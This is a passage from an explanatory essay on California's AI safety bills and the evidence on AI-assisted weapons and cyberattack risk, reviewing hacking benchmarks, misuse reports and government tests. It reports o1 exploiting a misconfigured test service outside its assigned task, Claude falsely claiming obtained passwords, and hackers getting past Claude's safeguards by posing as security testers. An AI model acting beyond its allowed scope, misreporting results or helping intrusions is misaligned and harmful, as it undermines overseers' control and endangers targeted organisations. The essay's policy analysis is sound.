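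Newsom vetoed the bill 17 days later, but he did not adopt the coalition's view that the danger was theoretical. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Lofgren praised the veto in a statement, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and repeated that any framework should rest on "empirical data".

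Newsom didn't define the phrase, but he seems to have wanted evidence of how dangerous capabilities change from one generation of models to the next. That is a better standard for a bill about future models than Lofgren's, which was evidence of harm from existing ones. Very little public evidence met Newsom's standard in September 2024. RAND and OpenAI had each tested models from only one point in time, so the case for a trend depended on OpenAI's change of rating, the expert's remark in Bloomberg and Anthropic's forecasts.

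This reason for a veto has a problem, however, because SB 1047 would have produced some of the data Newsom wanted by making developers test each covered model and keep detailed records. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, but offered no evidence of such a trend either.

### The 2025 report and SB 53

Newsom then convened a working group on frontier AI, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025. In a passage quoted by the California State Senate, the group wrote that evidence of models contributing to CBRN risks "for novices" had grown since its March draft.

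The report relied heavily on developers' own disclosures. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that its models were nearing, and sometimes exceeding, expert performance on tests of potentially dangerous biological knowledge. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons.

These disclosures came within the year that Bengio and colleagues had named, and they are evidence for the supporters' forecast. But they are judgements about what a company could no longer rule out, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit for novices on the core tasks.

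Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, drew on the working group's report. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", without prescribing any particular tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the new definition, which differs from SB 1047's in ways that matter for evidence:

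| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of a weapons harm | "mass casualties", with no number | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| The model's part | caused or materially enabled the harm | materially contributed by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon |
| Excluded information | what an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model | what is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model |

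The last change fixes SB 1047's odd baseline, which counted smaller AI models among the other sources. Under SB 53, a developer can't excuse its model's answer by showing that another general-purpose model would give the same one. Property damage now counts for weapons too, as the Future of Life Institute had wanted in 2024. "Expert-level assistance" is also closer to what developers already test.

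Evidence from real users has also begun to appear. Anthropic has published a 154-page report on misuse that includes case studies involving biological weapons. The *Washington Examiner*, in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, called this the industry's first known admission of its kind. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes the cases more cautiously. The tests of 2023 and 2024 could not show whether people wanted this help. Blocked attempts are evidence that some people may, but not of how far they would have got.

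Anthropic currently rates its models against two thresholds, one for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. SB 1047's weapons clause did not require a weapon to be novel, so the lower threshold more closely matches the harm California legislators were debating in 2024.

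## Tests and records of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks had caused far more than $500 million in damage before SB 1047. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed to the *Wired* journalist Andy Greenberg that the US government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The drug maker Merck alone lost about $870 million.

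Another such attack happened in February 2024, the month Wiener introduced the bill. A ransomware gang shut down Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the American health system. Its owner, UnitedHealth, estimated in July that the attack would cost it at least $2.3 billion that year, and the final figure was about $3.1 billion. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the intruders used a stolen password to enter a system without multi-factor authentication, then spent nine days inside the network before deploying the ransomware.

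Neither attack is known to have involved AI, so AI's contribution to cyberattack harms was still theoretical, though the harms themselves had occurred. NetChoice and its allies called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical", but they quoted only the weapons clause and didn't mention cyberattacks.

The Change Healthcare attack also suggests that damage can depend less on the intruders' skill than on how many other organisations rely on the victim. A model might therefore contribute to a $500 million attack without being especially good at hacking. But criminals could already cause that much damage without a model, which makes it harder to show that models add to the risk.

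### Models hacking on their own

The boldest claims about AI hacking in 2024 came from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In February, the group published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024). They gave GPT-4 a web browser and some public documents on web security, and instructed it to hack practice websites without telling it what flaws the sites had. Given five tries at each of 15 flaws, GPT-4 exploited 11. GPT-3.5 exploited one, and eight open models exploited none.

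The group also tested GPT-4 on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. GPT-4 found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024) that ordinary tools could already find and exploit the same kinds of flaws, and that the study hadn't compared GPT-4 with any of them. Without that comparison, the study couldn't determine GPT-4's marginal risk.

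Gandhi was probably referring to this paper when telling House Democrats that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary web-hacking capabilities". That description is fair, even cautious. But Gandhi used it to support the claim that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical", and one harmless flaw in 50 neglected websites is very weak evidence about attacks on critical infrastructure.

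In the group's next paper, Fang, Bindu and colleagues' *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the researchers tested models on 15 publicly known flaws in real software. Such flaws remain dangerous until users install a fix. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them when it had a description of the flaw, but only one when it didn't. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions. Two standard security scanners also failed, although they could not run on several of the flaws.

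Rohlf found in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that working attacks on 11 of the flaws were already online, where GPT-4 could have looked them up. GPT-4 failed to exploit one flaw when Rohlf gave it the description but no web access. The researchers who ran the original test had withheld their prompts for ethical reasons, so outsiders could not check how GPT-4 had succeeded.

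Rohlf is probably right that the experiment doesn't show GPT-4 working out attacks for itself. But the nine weaker models failed at the same task, so using a published attack was not trivial. A cheap tool that only applied published attacks could still be useful to criminals, because organisations are often slow to install fixes. Fang and colleagues estimated that each successful attack cost $8.80, compared with $25 for an expert's time.

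In June 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues addressed part of this objection in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. They had several copies of GPT-4 work as a team, with one planning and others specialising in particular kinds of flaw. They did not describe the flaws to the model and checked that it didn't look them up. The team exploited 53% of the flaws within five tries, and 33% of individual tries succeeded.

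This is the strongest result of the three, but the targets were mostly modest web applications, such as a travel journal and a ticket-booking system. In at least one case, the researchers gave the model a working login. Fang and colleagues noted that after breaking in, an intruder usually has to move further into the network to do harm.

Other researchers tested models on "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which players break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) published results for five unnamed models in May. In August, Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested leading models on 40 professional-level challenges from recent competitions (*Cybench*, 2024). In September, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* gave results for more than a hundred challenges.

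| Test | Tries per challenge | School level | University level | Professional level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, best models | 3 | more than half of 83 | little progress on 12 | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, best model | 1 | not tested | not tested | 17.5% of 40 |
| OpenAI, o1-preview | 12 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the challenges and the number of tries differed. But in all three tests, models solved some of the easier problems and failed at most of the hard ones. The hardest Cybench challenge had taken the fastest human team nearly 25 hours, and no model working without hints solved one that had taken more than 11 minutes.

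These scores probably understate what a determined attacker could have got from the same models. Cybench, for instance, gave each model only 15 rounds of action per challenge. But o1-preview solved several of its professional challenges through shortcuts that the organisers hadn't foreseen, so those results may reflect the design of the challenges more than the model's ability.

OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk "low" in the same document that raised its CBRN rating to "medium". The document also described an incident that the model's success rates don't reflect. One challenge failed to start because of a fault in OpenAI's testing system. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured service and used it to restart the challenge in a way that revealed the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless, but the model had improvised outside its assigned task.

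### Volunteers with and without Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's technical paper on the security of Llama 3, contained the main public study of how much a model helps human attackers. Sixty-two Meta employees tried to break into practice systems. Half were experts in offensive security, and the others had technical jobs but no such expertise.

Each volunteer spent an hour attacking one system with search engines but no language model, then an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of an attack each person completed, from surveying the target to gaining greater control over it.

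With Llama 3, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant. No novice finished every phase, with or without the model.

Everyone worked without the model first, so this was not a strictly controlled experiment. The volunteers may have done better in the second hour because they had practised, which would make Llama 3 look more helpful than it was. Some also had meetings to get to if the session overran, which would have the opposite effect. Wan and colleagues acknowledged both problems and warned that the study could detect only large effects. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that Llama 3 turned novices into capable hackers within an hour, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

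In another test, Meta had Llama 3 try, without human help, to attack a Windows server with known flaws. In 85 runs, the model often identified the services running on the server, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. The researchers used a simple set-up and acknowledged that skilled attackers might get more from the model by retraining it or giving it better tools.

### What real hackers were doing

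On 14 February 2024, a week after Wiener introduced SB 1047, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five state-linked hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft thwart state-affiliated attackers' malicious use of AI*, the groups used the models to research companies and security tools, translate technical articles, fix code and write phishing messages. One group also researched satellite communications and radar.

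Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described attackers as using AI as "another productivity tool", and said the company had not yet seen any particularly novel AI-enabled attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) likewise concluded that the company's models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking. Both companies had good evidence of what the attackers asked the models to do, but much less of what happened afterwards.

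Supporters of the bill could point out that hostile governments were already trying to use AI in their operations, so misuse wasn't hypothetical. Opponents could reply that those governments' hackers had gained little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Most of what the hackers did would also have fallen outside the bill's cyber clause, which covered only attacks that a model conducted or gave precise instructions for.

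Three weeks earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of at least 95%. The centre expected most of the increase to come from existing methods, with AI helping attackers research targets and deceive people. It expected less skilled criminals to benefit most. It thought advanced uses would remain limited to well-resourced groups and were unlikely before 2025.

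The centre's forecast was probably the best official support for the general claim that AI would make cyberattacks worse. It was weaker support for the bill, because more and better phishing does not amount to an attack on critical infrastructure that causes $500 million in damage. The centre also gave no figure for the increase it expected, so the forecast's accuracy is hard to judge afterwards.

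### The months after the veto

OpenAI published *Influence and cyber operations: an update* on 9 October, too late for Newsom's decision on 29 September. The report described more than 20 operations the company had disrupted that year. One involved CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian-linked group known for attacking equipment at water utilities. The group had asked ChatGPT about industrial control devices. OpenAI concluded that its members had learned nothing they could not have got from public tools without AI. The case is still notable because the group had a record of attacking the kind of infrastructure the bill named.

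On 1 November, Google announced that an AI system called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In July, Wan and colleagues had written that there was no evidence of AI outperforming conventional tools and methods at finding flaws in real programs of realistic size. The Big Sleep result was a first step towards such evidence, though Google's researchers thought a conventional tool built for that target would probably have done at least as well.

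For about a year after that, the companies' own assessments changed little. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* again rated cybersecurity risk "low". OpenAI's later *o3 and o4-mini System Card* used a revised scale and placed both models below its "high" threshold. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, whose activities included hacking, scams and influence campaigns. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to KERO's *Evolution, not revolution*.

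### An AI-run espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers got past its safeguards partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

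In 2024, the state-linked groups had used models for much the same tasks as an office worker might. In the operation Anthropic reported, a model carried out most of the work, which is much closer to the part of SB 1047's cyber clause about a model conducting an attack itself. However, the purpose was to steal information, and Anthropic did not report any disruption on the scale needed to meet the bill's damage requirement.

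### Claude Mythos Preview and the 2026 tests

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

Anthropic later tested how well Mythos Preview could turn security fixes into attacks. An expert can tell from a fix roughly where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is still exposed. The model built eight working attacks on its own from 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser. Comparing only the scores with GPT-4's 13 out of 15 in 2024 would be misleading, because a modern browser is a far harder target than most of the software in that study. Anthropic noted that an attacker would still need to find victims, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

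AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, also tested Mythos Preview. It solved 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges, which no model could finish before April 2025, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Cybersecurity analysis*. It was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that these abilities were emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's attack simulations at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

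AISI also measures how long a task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded even that trend. Both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set, which take an expert up to 12 hours. The limit in Cybench two years earlier had been 11 minutes. The two measures differ, but no plausible adjustment would account for a gap that large.

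This is close to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom said SB 1047 lacked. It came from a government institute with no product to sell, and it supports the view that the abilities of models in 2024 were a poor guide to those of models in the next few years.

AISI acknowledged that the simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. In this respect they were easier to attack than real networks, because a model could set off many alerts without being shut out. This is a serious limitation, since a well-run power company would have people watching its network. But not every important company notices intruders quickly, and those at Change Healthcare went unnoticed for nine days.

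As of early December 2026, no attack publicly attributed to AI appears to have caused $500 million in damage. However, it is hard to tell from a victim's network whether the intruder used a model, so some AI-assisted attacks may not have been identified as such. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the hackers had used its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a record.
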